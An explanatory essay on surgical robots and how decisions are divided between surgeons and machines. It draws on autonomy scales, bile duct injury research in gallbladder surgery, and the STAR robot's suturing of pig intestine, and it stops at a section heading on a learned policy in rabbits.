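# Surgical Robots and Surgeons: Who Decides When a Case Is Unfamiliar

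## What surgical robots do today and what surgeons decide

A surgical robot is a powered, computer-controlled machine that holds surgical instruments and moves them in or against a patient's body. Surgeons first used one in 1985, for brain biopsies. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the robotic share of general surgery from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. Procedures on the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, rose by about 18% in 2025, according to MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026*. Nearly all surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves them. The few that cut by themselves follow a plan that a surgeon has drawn or approved.

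The removal of a gallbladder shows how the work divides. In the usual robotic version the surgeon works through four narrow tubes in the abdominal wall. The surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears the tissue around the duct and the artery that lead to it, closes both with clips, cuts them, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. Five decisions come up along the way, roughly in this order:

1. **Whether to operate.** Surgeon and patient settle this beforehand, from symptoms, scans and the patient's general health. The robot has no part in it.
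2. **By which approach.** The surgeon chooses between an open operation, hand-held keyhole instruments (laparoscopy) and the robot. The robot is one of the options and contributes nothing to the choice.
3. **Where to dissect.** The surgeon decides from the camera picture. The robot takes part by supplying the picture and carrying each hand movement to the instrument tips.
4. **When it is safe to cut.** The surgeon decides, and should first have obtained the critical view of safety, a particular view of the anatomy that shows what is about to be cut. The robot again supplies the picture, with no judgement about what is in it.
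5. **When to change the plan.** The surgeon may switch to an open operation or choose a bail-out, a safer substitute for the planned one. The robot takes part only in the sense that its own breakdown can be the reason.

The fifth decision is the hardest to write down in advance, though surgeons do try. Before removing gallbladders from two pigs for *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) set three grounds for abandoning the robot: unstable circulation, a view or working space too poor to continue safely, and a technical limit of the machine. A person had to notice any of these problems and call a halt.

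### Teleoperation

The da Vinci is teleoperated, meaning that its instruments copy the movements a surgeon makes at a console. The surgeon looks into a stereo display and holds a pair of handles. Sensors in the handles measure the surgeon's hand movements, and a computer filters out tremor, scales the remaining movement, and moves the instruments accordingly. With a scaling factor of one third, three centimetres of hand movement become one centimetre at the instrument's tip.

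The arm must also keep each instrument pivoting about the point where it passes through the abdominal wall, because sideways movement there would tear the tissue. Engineers call this point the remote centre of motion, and on a purpose-built robot the arm's mechanism holds it in place.

The robot adds steadiness, finer movement, a jointed wrist inside the body and a three-dimensional view. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues call this arrangement transparent teleoperation and point out that the robot makes no decisions. If the surgeon steers the scissors to the wrong duct, the robot will cut it. MedTech Dive reports that Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, recently added video replay during the operation and a gauge of the force on the tissue. Both give the surgeon more information, but the surgeon still makes the decisions.

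The two pig operations were also teleoperated. One senior surgeon sat at the console for both and directed a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid that the team had fitted with laparoscopic instruments. Many readers will have got a different impression from the headlines that followed the study's publication in *Nature* in July 2026. The headlines of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) and The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* don't mention a surgeon, although both articles explain that surgeons controlled the robots.

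The machine was a rough substitute for a da Vinci. Liang and colleagues measured a lag of about 156 milliseconds between the surgeon's hand and the robot's, slightly above the 150 that earlier work treats as desirable. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, and time at the controls fell from 56 minutes to 32. The surgeons placed the clips with ordinary laparoscopic tools because nobody had a clip applier that fitted the robot. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. Neither operation met the criteria for abandoning the robot.

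UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes the humanoids more favorably than the study does. It says two humanoids working side by side performed one of the two operations. According to the study, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and retracted tissue in the first case, and a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both. One of the surgeons also told the university that the humanoid is as precise as an existing surgical robot. In the study's bench test, 13 surgeons moved pegs across a board and back, averaging 560 seconds and about six errors on the humanoid, compared with 118 seconds and one to two errors on a da Vinci.

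In February, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) had described a smaller experiment in which the same model of robot held the camera while a surgeon operated on the sinuses of a cadaver. The team wrote that the operator met the cognitive demands "for now". Both teams tested whether a humanoid robot can hold and move instruments well enough for surgery, but not whether it can choose what to do with them.

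### Levels of autonomy

Surgeons and engineers usually describe how much a robot does by itself with a level of autonomy from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) introduced the scale in *Medical robotics*, adapting the idea from self-driving cars. In the table below, the examples for levels 0 and 1 follow Attanasio and colleagues. Those for levels 2 and 3 follow Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, which reviews the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market.

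| Level | What the robot does by itself | Device in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; it follows the user's commands | da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the instrument while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Mako (joint replacement) |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts and monitors | AquaBeam (prostate) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy for a task, which the surgeon selects or approves | TSolution One (hip and knee) |
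| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None that the FDA had cleared by December 2023 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with no human | None |

From level 0 to level 2, the surgeon hands over more and more of the movement. From level 3 upwards, the robot or its software also begins to take over some of the planning and decision-making, first by proposing a plan and then by acting on its own medical decisions. In 2017 Yang and colleagues described level 5 as science fiction.

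Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records and found 49 distinct surgical robots. They placed 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none higher. Their version of the scale starts at level 1, so that level includes purely teleoperated machines, which the 2017 scale puts at level 0. They also counted robot models rather than operations. A da Vinci in daily use counts the same as a specialised device that few hospitals own, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often patients are treated with a robot that has any autonomy.

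The count closed in December 2023, and nobody seems to have published a newer one by level. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) still relied on it this August. The total has grown since then. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'surgical robotics'* lists clearances of the Dexter robot for hernia repair in 2024 and gallbladder removal in May 2025, and *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems* (Alexander, 2025) reported clearances for two more manufacturers at the end of 2025.

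The grades themselves are less firm than the percentages make them look, because authors grade the same machines differently. Lee and colleagues put the AquaBeam at level 2, while Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, put it at level 3. Robots that cut bone to an approved plan have the widest spread:

- level 2 for dental robots that drill the jaw for an implant, in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*;
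- level 3 for the TSolution One, in Lee and colleagues' review;
- level 4 for robotic bone milling in general, according to Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, who give laser eye surgery the same grade.

The grades vary partly because the devices differ, but mostly because authors define autonomy differently. Gumbs and colleagues look at who performs the step that alters the tissue. They grade laser eye surgery high because, after the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, the laser makes the flap and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. Under the 2017 wording, however, a level 4 robot must make medical decisions. The laser makes none, since it follows settings the surgeon entered, so level 2 seems more accurate.

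*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that splits autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. One can then ask who performs each function on any given machine. On a da Vinci, the surgeon generates and selects the options, directs every movement of the execution and monitors the result.

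### Robots that cut to an approved plan

The four functions are divided differently in bone milling for a joint replacement. A robot such as the TSolution One can hollow out or shape the bone so that the implant fits closely.

Before the operation, planning software uses a scan of the patient to propose where the implant should sit and which bone to remove. The surgeon reviews the proposal, changes it if necessary and approves it. In the operating room, the surgeon exposes the joint and registers it, which means matching the real bone to the bone in the scan, typically by touching a set of points on its surface with a probe. The robot then mills the cavity in a programmed sequence while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor, ready to stop the robot.

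Software generates options, the surgeon chooses the plan, and the robot carries out a step by itself while the surgeon watches and can take over. This arrangement is called supervised autonomy. The robot does not decide whether a patient needs a new hip, and if the bone turns out to be softer than the scan suggested, the surgeon decides what to do.

With the AquaBeam, which treats an enlarged prostate with a high-pressure jet of water (a procedure called Aquablation), the surgeon also makes the plan. Using ultrasound and a camera in the urethra, the surgeon marks the cross-section of the prostate, the angle and depth of the jet, and the contours of the tissue to remove. The robot then moves the jet according to that plan. Khanna and colleagues note that it cannot operate outside the limits the surgeon has set and that a surgeon always supervises it. Its grade is probably disputed because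 the robot removes tissue without a hand on the controls, which looks like a high level of autonomy, but the surgeon sets every boundary of the cut.

Most machines that work this way operate on bone and other hard tissue, largely because bone is rigid. Six numbers describe a bone's position and orientation, three for each. From these, the computer can calculate where every point of the bone lies, including points nobody has touched, so the plan made on last week's scan still fits. If the leg shifts, the computer updates the six numbers and continues.

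Soft tissue can't be matched to a scan with a fixed set of numbers, because it moves and changes shape during surgery. A gallbladder, for example, moves with each breath, stretches when an instrument pulls it, and changes shape with every cut. Attanasio and colleagues call planning on soft tissue an open problem because the tissue is hard to model and matching it to earlier images is less reliable. The pigs' breathing was also a nuisance for the humanoid team, since it moved the points around which the instruments had to pivot.

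Aquablation is an exception to the rule, since the prostate is soft too, but it involves little handling of tissue. The jet erodes a region with known borders, and the robot does not have to grasp, stretch or sew anything, whereas dissecting a gallbladder consists largely of grasping and stretching.

Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine behaves predictably and makes small corrections as conditions vary, but fails if they vary too much. An autonomous machine can make large changes by replanning its task. By these definitions, a bone-milling robot is automatic. It does well because the surgeon, the scan and the rigid anatomy keep the variation small before it starts to cut.

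### Robots that learn from examples

For soft tissue, many researchers have stopped trying to write out every movement in advance and instead train a policy, a learned program that turns the robot's camera images and other sensor readings into its next movement. One common method is imitation learning, which adjusts the policy until it reproduces recorded human performances of a task. Each recording, called a demonstration, captures one performance, such as a surgeon tying a knot, and stores the camera picture together with the motion of the instruments. Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025) covered an experiment in which a learned system controlled a da Vinci during a gallbladder removal.

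A policy depends on the new case resembling those it was trained on, because it has no approved map to follow. Distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. If every demonstration showed a thin-walled, healthy gallbladder, an inflamed one stuck to the bowel would be a shift. An experienced surgeon may have seen dozens of such gallbladders, but for the robot this would be an unfamiliar situation, meaning a patient, finding or event unlike those in its training data.

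Very little of this has reached patients. Of the 49 robots Lee and colleagues counted, two had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped match the patient to images, steer the camera and take measurements. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learned surgical control published up to March 2026. Most of the systems had learned a single skill on one fixed set-up and worked poorly with other procedures, other instruments and variation in anatomy. The reviewers found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) operating by itself on a living person.

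## The view that the surgeon should decide and operate

Some surgeons want to keep the da Vinci's arrangement, in which one person makes the decisions and directs every movement. Porter, Jorge and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *White paper*, their review of robotic gallbladder removal. The 19 surgeons, writing for committees of SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, say robotic surgery "must be viewed as a tool" and a surgeon must be able to operate safely when the machine fails. They want any artificial intelligence in the robot to supplement surgical judgement, not replace it. Several consult for robot manufacturers, so they are probably not motivated by hostility to the machines.

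Shahid and colleagues cite a similar argument by Battaglia and co-authors, who want designers to start from the surgeon's intentions, behaviour and mental limits, and to build robots that enhance human expertise rather than replace it. Neither group insists that a human must always direct every cut. Porter and colleagues even allow that robots may one day replace surgeons. Support for the stricter claim, that whoever decides should also operate, has to come from research into how surgeons make decisions and mistakes.

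### How surgeons decide during an operation

*How do surgeons make intraoperative decisions?* describes four strategies. A surgeon may recognise a situation and take the action it brings to mind, apply a rule, compare several options, or invent a new one. A surgeon who sees a small artery spurting will usually clamp it at once, but may spend several minutes comparing ways to free a piece of bowel from scar tissue.

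Experience seems to let surgeons make routine decisions by recognising the next step, which medical students have to work out. *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which medical students, trainee surgeons and senior surgeons watched videos of gallbladder removals and then considered the next step. When the video did not state that step, the students showed more activity than the other two groups in a part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to uncertainty. When the video stated it, no group showed activity there.

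Surgeons compare options as well as relying on recognition. Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011), in *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, asked 24 senior surgeons to recall an operation and its most important decision. The surgeons had made 46% of these decisions quickly and intuitively, and 50% by deliberately comparing courses of action. Emergencies and time pressure made no difference to the split. The percentages are rough because they come from memories of a small number of operations.

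A surgeon also has to notice when to switch from working automatically to thinking with effort. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) proposed that experts do most things automatically, and that making this switch when needed is a central part of their judgement. For *‘Slowing Down When You Should’* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons about such moments. Some were planned, because a step is always delicate (tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid) or because a scan had shown something abnormal. Others were unexpected, such as when a tumour was stuck to its surroundings. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence influenced the switch.

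Chess provides a cleaner test of whether experts need to deliberate. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters' games at about three minutes per move with their games at 7.5 seconds per move. In the faster games, the share of moves that a chess program marked as blunders rose from 20% to 27%, and the average error per move nearly doubled. Chess players can see everything relevant to the position, while surgeons never have complete information about a case, but the result counts against the idea that expertise is recognition alone. A robot's learned policy cannot stop to reconsider unless engineers add that ability.

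### A badly inflamed gallbladder

Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. The cystic duct, which comes from the gallbladder, joins it to form the common bile duct. Removing a gallbladder means cutting the cystic duct, which the patient can do without. Cutting the common bile duct by mistake can lead to repeated operations, long-term illness and an earlier death. *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-Society Practice Guideline*, by Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, reports major bile duct injury rates of 0.15% to 0.36% in large studies.

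The critical view of safety, which surgeons introduced in 1995, is a check before any such cut. It has three criteria:

1. The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the space between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver.
2. The surgeon has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the cystic plate, the layer that attaches it to the liver.
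3. The surgeon can see two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder.

If all three conditions hold, the two structures should be the cystic duct and its artery. Clearing the tissue around a duct would show whether it only runs past the gallbladder.

Brunt and colleagues report that surgeons who try for this view obtain it in 90% to 95% of cases. They found no study that directly compared it with other methods, so their recommendation is based on expert opinion and indirect evidence. For example, in one series of 528 bile duct injuries from Amsterdam, the operative notes recorded the view in only 33.

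Now suppose the patient has moderate acute inflammation. In one study in the guideline, which compared 158 injured patients with 623 uninjured ones, the odds of a bile duct injury were about 2.4 times higher for such patients than for those without inflammation. The surgeon has read the scan and plans to slow down near the ducts. But the gallbladder is thick and rigid, its neck has fused with the common duct and covers the cystic duct, and the tissue in the triangle bleeds whenever an instrument touches it. To meet the first criterion, the surgeon would have to cut into tissue that may contain the common duct. Under the SAGES safety programme, surgeons should stop dissecting before they enter such a zone, which leaves five options.

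The surgeon first images the bile ducts, if they can do so safely. In cholangiography, the surgeon makes a small cut in what appears to be the cystic duct, injects dye and takes an X-ray. This requires time and extra staff and involves some radiation, and in robotic surgery the team may have to move the robot's arms to fit the X-ray machine in. The small cut can also extend into the common duct. Across 14 studies with 2.5 million operations, the odds of injury were about a fifth lower with cholangiography, although the risk-adjusted estimate was also compatible with no benefit. A Swedish registry showed a clearer benefit in patients with acute inflammation, whose odds of injury with cholangiography were less than half the odds without it.

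The da Vinci also has a camera that detects a fluorescent dye, which makes bile ducts glow. This method is quicker and easier, but Porter and colleagues note that the light penetrates only 5 to 10 millimetres. In a trial of 639 patients, surgeons detected the ducts roughly 40% to 70% less often when inflammation was moderate or severe, so the method works worst on patients like the one in this example.

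If the anatomy is still unclear, the surgeon can remove part of the gallbladder and leave the part nearest the ducts. A review of 30 studies with about 1,200 patients found a bile duct injury rate of 0.08% with this operation. However, 18% of the patients leaked bile afterwards and 3.1% had stones left behind. In a Dutch comparison, 34% of patients who had the partial operation needed a further intervention, compared with 18% of those whose surgeons converted to open surgery and removed the whole gallbladder.

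Converting to open surgery lets the surgeon feel the tissue, but the wound is larger and recovery is slower. In the same Dutch comparison, 17% of patients had a wound infection after a converted, complete removal, compared with 6% after a partial one. Opening the abdomen also doesn't guarantee that the surgeon will see what has happened. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 injuries. Surgeons had converted 33 of those operations because they could not see well enough, and they discovered the injury in only six of them.

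The surgeon can also stop, have the gallbladder drained through a tube in the skin, and operate once the inflammation has settled, often six weeks or more later. The patient keeps a diseased gallbladder in the meantime and faces a second procedure. In a Canadian study of 890 patients with these tubes, 40% had their gallbladder removed within a year and 18% died in that time. Doctors often choose the tube for people who are too frail for surgery, so the death rate is a poor guide to the risk of stopping in a healthier patient.

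Calling a colleague is the last of the six steps in the SAGES programme, though a surgeon can do it at any point. It keeps the patient under anaesthetic longer, and a small hospital may have nobody to call at night. Porter and colleagues give no figures for how much it helps. One likely advantage is that the colleague has not yet settled on an interpretation of the anatomy.

When neither the critical view nor imaging makes the anatomy clear, Brunt and colleagues suggest considering partial removal of the gallbladder instead of removing all of it. When inflammation is severe, they let the surgeon choose between keyhole and open surgery based on skill and comfort with each. This advice is also expert opinion, because they found no direct comparison of the alternatives.

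### Why the same person should decide and operate

That advice already makes the decision depend on who will carry it out. Partial removal by keyhole surgery may be the best option for one surgeon and a poor one for a colleague who has never done it.

The argument rests on more than skill, because surgeons also learn about tissue by handling it. A band of scar and a small duct can look alike under a layer of fat, but they may stretch and move differently when an instrument pulls them. Surgeons sometimes cut the common duct deliberately because they believe it is the cystic duct. Way and colleagues believe keyhole surgery made this injury more common mainly because surgeons lost their sense of touch, and less because they lost depth perception or because the camera's viewpoint was fixed.

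Handling tissue also changes what the surgeon sees. In six of the videotaped operations that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon pulled the gallbladder towards the patient's head instead of sideways. This lined up the cystic duct with the common duct and made one look like the other. If a robot did the pulling and the surgeon only approved the cut, the surgeon would be relying on a view that the robot's movements had helped to create.

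Teleoperation is a problem for this argument, since most surgeons at a console already have little or no sense of touch. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* acknowledges that this may affect their decisions, but suggests that experience and three-dimensional vision can help to compensate. A robot could also measure the force on the tissue and show it to a supervising surgeon, though the measurement may not convey everything a hand would feel. Whoever decides needs the information that comes from handling the tissue, but that doesn't mean the same person must handle it.

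A second argument is that the right choice depends partly on what the patient values. One patient may accept a higher chance of a bile leak to avoid a large wound. Another, who lives hours from the nearest hospital, may prefer whatever is least likely to require a return visit. Data can help to estimate how often leaks and infections occur, but not how much a particular person would mind them. *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making* (Gunaratnam and Bernstein, 2018) points out that surgeons often have to choose between treatments without guidelines or strong trial evidence. The patient's preferences count for more in those cases.

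The patient is unconscious when the choice arises, so the surgeon has to rely on an earlier conversation or guess. Pauley and colleagues found that surgeons' own tolerance of risk influences how they manage risk. A cautious surgeon may open the abdomen of a patient who would have preferred to take the chance. This argument is a good reason for a person to discuss the bail-outs with the patient before the operation, but it has little bearing on whether the surgeon or the robot then operates.

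The third argument is that the worst events are rare, so a robot has few examples to learn from, while a surgeon can reason from anatomy about an arrangement that nobody has filmed. Brunt and colleagues estimate that a trial of cholangiography would need at least 4,500 patients in each group to show a difference in injuries. Shahid and colleagues say that large sets of labelled expert recordings are scarce across surgery. Way and colleagues had unedited video for only 22 of the 252 injuries they studied.

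But surgeons have few examples too. At a rate of 0.3%, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would cause a major injury about once every three years, and might never see the same pattern twice. Brunt and colleagues estimate that 2,300 to 3,000 such injuries occur in the United States each year. If hospitals recorded and shared these cases, they would soon have far more examples than any surgeon sees in a career. Much of today's shortage comes from how hospitals keep records.

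### The surgeons' own record

The 252 injuries are the most serious evidence against leaving everything to surgeons. Way and colleagues attributed 97% of them mainly to misperception and only 3% to faulty technique. In the most common type, 61% of the total, the surgeon dissected the common duct cleanly, mistook it for the cystic duct and deliberately cut it. In 75% of the operations, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised only 15 injuries early enough to limit the damage.

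Surgeons often failed to correct the mistake even when they had clear evidence of it. Of 60 routine cholangiograms, 43 showed the injury, and surgeons read nine of those correctly. When they took an X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some surgeons also recorded unexpected findings in their operative notes without recognising them as signs of the mistake. Way and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement already made. In their literature review, *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, Dekker and Hugh (2008) also concentrate on cognitive errors, including mental shortcuts that surgeons apply where they don't fit.

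The 97% figure depends partly on how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They counted a case as misperception if the surgeon damaged an unseen duct while believing it to be a safe distance away, an error others might call poor judgement. They also studied only injured patients referred by other doctors, so nobody can tell from this series how often surgeons had the same illusion and corrected it in time.

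Still, the findings show a weakness in the idea of slowing down. Surgeons have to sense that something is wrong before they switch to careful thinking, and many of these surgeons sensed nothing wrong. In 57 of the operations, the surgeon's report mentioned nothing unusual. The critical view is meant to address this weakness because it requires the same check whether or not the surgeon feels uneasy.

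Many surgeons don't carry out the check properly. Porter and colleagues cite a study of 50 publicly available videos of robotic gallbladder removals, in which reviewers judged that four achieved the critical view. The surgeons who shared the videos presumably thought they were good examples. In a large multicentre review, documentation showed the view in fewer than 60% of cases. Surgeons' assessments of their own compliance are also unreliable. Porter and colleagues say it is unclear whether surgeons don't know the principles or choose to skip them.

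Results also vary by surgeon. *Prevention of bile duct injury* reports that some surgeons cause significantly fewer injuries than others, and that rates are higher in a surgeon's early cases. Porter and colleagues put the learning curve for gallbladder and related operations at 20 to 48 cases. In the trial of fluorescent dye, more experienced surgeons identified the ducts more often. These findings suggest that a surgeon who rarely meets a badly inflamed gallbladder will handle it worse than one who sees them every week. The evidence is indirect, since a beginner's first cases are an imperfect guide to how an experienced surgeon handles unusual ones.

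The quality of the same surgeon's decisions may also vary over a day. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* suggests that fatigue may impair deliberate decisions, such as how to manage an unexpected anatomical variant, more than quick ones, because deliberate decisions take sustained concentration. Choosing a bail-out procedure late in a long operating day would be one such decision.

### The defenders' reply

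Defenders of this view can point out that surgeons seldom cause these injuries. Way and colleagues used an estimate of one in 1,000 operations, which is lower than later figures, and thought it might be close to the limit of human performance with the technology of the time. A robot would have to do at least as well, and proving that would take a very large trial. Brunt and colleagues say that detecting a fall in injuries from 0.3% to 0.1% would require 9,000 patients. Robots that learn their skills from data are far from being tested on that scale.

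A robot might also make the same mistake. It would work from a similar camera picture, with the same connective tissue hiding the cystic duct. If its training recordings included operations in which the surgeon had confused the two ducts, and nobody had labelled them as errors, it would learn to make the same wrong cut. Surgeons' errors are therefore weak evidence that machines already identify anatomy better, though they are a reason to improve how both people and machines do it.

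Porter and colleagues see better surgical practice as the remedy. They recommend coaching, pauses before cutting, and review of operative videos. They also propose that surgeons new to the robot pass simulation tests and complete perhaps eight to twelve supervised operations before working independently. They cite evidence that coaching combined with cognitive training helps surgeons recognize the critical view.

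This is the less convincing part of the reply, because the critical view has been available for three decades and surgeons still often fail to obtain it. Way and colleagues expected some benefit from education, but warned that extra training in other high-risk occupations has had disappointing and short-lived effects on such errors. They thought technology was more likely to help, in particular a simpler way to locate the ducts. One candidate is software that assesses the critical view during the operation, which a surgeon could use while still making the decision and operating.

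The defenders are more convincing when they question how much patients would gain if the robot took over the movements. Faulty technique was the main cause of only 3% of the 252 injuries, so steadier instruments would have prevented few of them. A surgeon who no longer dissected ordinary gallbladders would also have less practice when an inflamed one required an open operation.

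## The view that the surgeon should decide and the robot carry out steps

Steadier instruments would prevent few bile duct injuries, but they could matter more in operations that depend on repeating a small step well, such as joining two ends of bowel (an anastomosis). The surgeon decides where to make the join and then places about twenty stitches around it. If the stitches are unevenly spaced or too shallow, the bowel may leak. Supporters of supervised autonomy want the surgeon to keep deciding where the join goes and the robot to sew it.

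In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) set out this view at length. They expect surgeons to spend less time moving instruments and more time supervising. Surgeons would choose how much of each step to delegate based on their own experience, the difficulty of the case and the patient. For example, a surgeon might let the robot sew a long straight row, but place the awkward corner stitches by hand.

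Software could also help the surgeon decide. Granados and colleagues imagine a program that lists options for the next step, each with an estimated chance of a good outcome and a range showing how uncertain the estimate is. The surgeon would pick an option, alter it if necessary and carry it out, and the rest of the team would receive matching instructions.

They think AI will almost certainly become better than surgeons at predicting outcomes during an operation, yet they give three reasons why the surgeon should still choose:

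- While people still work in the operating room, nobody could easily say whether an error was the fault of the person, the software or the manufacturer.
- Software trained on past cases will struggle with emergencies, outliers and operations that nobody has tried before.
- The surgeon usually knows most about the circumstances, and the team is organised around the surgeon's authority.

New laws could settle the question of fault, and teams could learn to work differently. The argument about unusual cases is more durable, but it depends on the empirical claim that surgeons cope better than software with cases that neither has often seen.

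The rest of the team's jobs would change as well. The scrub nurse, who now hands over the instruments, would supervise a robot that does so and might set up and monitor the autonomous steps. The circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, would coordinate robots that fetch and restock supplies. Granados and colleagues also foresee new posts, such as an autonomy coordinator who monitors the workflow and calibrates sensors. All of this is a forecast, and they acknowledge that training and hiring cost money and that a team in which everyone can see the software's advice may become less sure who is in charge.

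In a commentary on the article, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University writes that such a team can keep patients safe only if the people and the robot share an awareness of the situation, the surgeon communicates clinical intentions clearly, and models of the individual patient keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries. Existing robots only partly meet these requirements.

### How the surgeon keeps control

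The basic safeguard is that the surgeon approves the robot's plan. One approval is enough for a bone-milling robot, but on soft tissue the system has to keep checking whether the plan still fits and prompt the surgeon for a new approval if it doesn't. Approval protects the patient only if the surgeon can recognise a bad plan on a screen.

The surgeon can also mark regions that the instrument may not enter. Software matches the borders of these regions to the patient and compares them with the position of the instrument's tip. Near a border, the robot resists the movement or stops. Engineers call these limits virtual fixtures. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* likens them to rails that hold a tool to its planned path and push back when the operator strays. Granados and colleagues mention virtual boundaries on robots for joint replacement, spinal surgery and brain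 surgery.

These boundaries help only to the extent that the stored borders match the patient's anatomy. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* warns that errors on the scale of a millimetre can damage a nerve or a blood vessel. When a gallbladder is badly inflamed, the surgeon would most want a boundary around the common bile duct, but may not know where the duct is. A misplaced boundary could even do harm by reassuring the surgeon about a cut that needed more thought.

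Another safeguard is a set of conditions that must all hold before the robot does something irreversible, such as cutting. Some are automatic checks on the machine, and others require a person to press or hold something.

Finally, the surgeon can veto a movement and take over. Hand-over, when control passes between surgeon and robot, is probably harder to manage on soft tissue than on bone. A surgeon can stop a bone cutter and lift it away, but a robot that stops halfway through a stitch leaves a needle in the bowel, and the surgeon has to continue from there. Giving control to the robot can also go wrong if the instruments are in a position it cannot work from.

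### STAR and the joining of pig intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) combined several of these safeguards in a keyhole operation on soft tissue. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, used it to join the small intestine of live pigs. One robotic arm held a motorised suturing tool and another held the camera. Engineers programmed how STAR planned and placed its stitches, rather than training it on recordings of surgeons, but a neural network detected pauses in the animal's breathing when the robot could measure the tissue and sew.

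The work proceeded in a cycle:

1. The team put fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue, which the camera could track even through blood.
2. The operator started the planning. STAR measured the tissue's surface, generated two suture plans and replaced any that would make the tool collide with the tissue.
3. The operator chose either evenly spaced stitches or the same layout with extra stitches in the corners, where a leak is harder to prevent.
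4. STAR placed a stitch, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, tightened the stitch and imaged the tissue again.
5. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 millimetres, STAR notified the operator, who started and approved a new plan. Otherwise it went on to the next stitch.

The operator chose between two layouts of stitches. People had already decided that the bowel needed joining, and where. The operator also had to notice when a stitch had missed, shift the tool by a few millimetres and have STAR repeat the stitch.

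Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. Four surgeons sewed it both with hand-held keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci. In the table, variation means the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| | STAR | Surgeons with da Vinci | Surgeons with hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 5 | 4 | 4 |
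| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Variation in depth | 30% | 33% | 54% |
| Average time (minutes) | 55 | 32 | 51 |

STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did with either method, and placed 83% of them correctly at the first attempt. Its stitch depth was not significantly more consistent than the da Vinci's, and it was much slower, mainly because of replanning and supervision. The figures for extra attempts are not directly comparable, because the surgeons' figures count the times the needle went in and came straight out again, while STAR's counts the times a person had to correct the robot's aim.

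The evidence from live animals is more limited. STAR operated on four pigs, and a surgeon with hand-held instruments operated on one for comparison. The team added human checks for these operations, including fine-tuning of the robot's starting position and approval before the needle fired. Twenty-nine of STAR's 86 stitches needed a manual adjustment, twice the rate on artificial bowel. Saeidi and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue that did not fit into the tool's jaw, and tools that bent under pressure. The surgeon repositioned the needle for nine of 21 stitches. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26.

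Saeidi and colleagues tested the joins after the pigs had lived for a week. Their table shows that two of STAR's four joins failed, at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch, while the other two and the surgeon's single join held up to the test's limit of 1.2. They conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a leak-free join, but these results are less reassuring. With five animals, STAR's failures could be chance, and so could the surgeon's success.

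STAR's results therefore support the claim about consistency on artificial tissue under controlled conditions. In live animals, the robot still needed someone who could see that a stitch had gone wrong. Saeidi and colleagues write that human supervision cannot be eliminated in complex and unpredictable surgery.

### A learned policy on live rabbits

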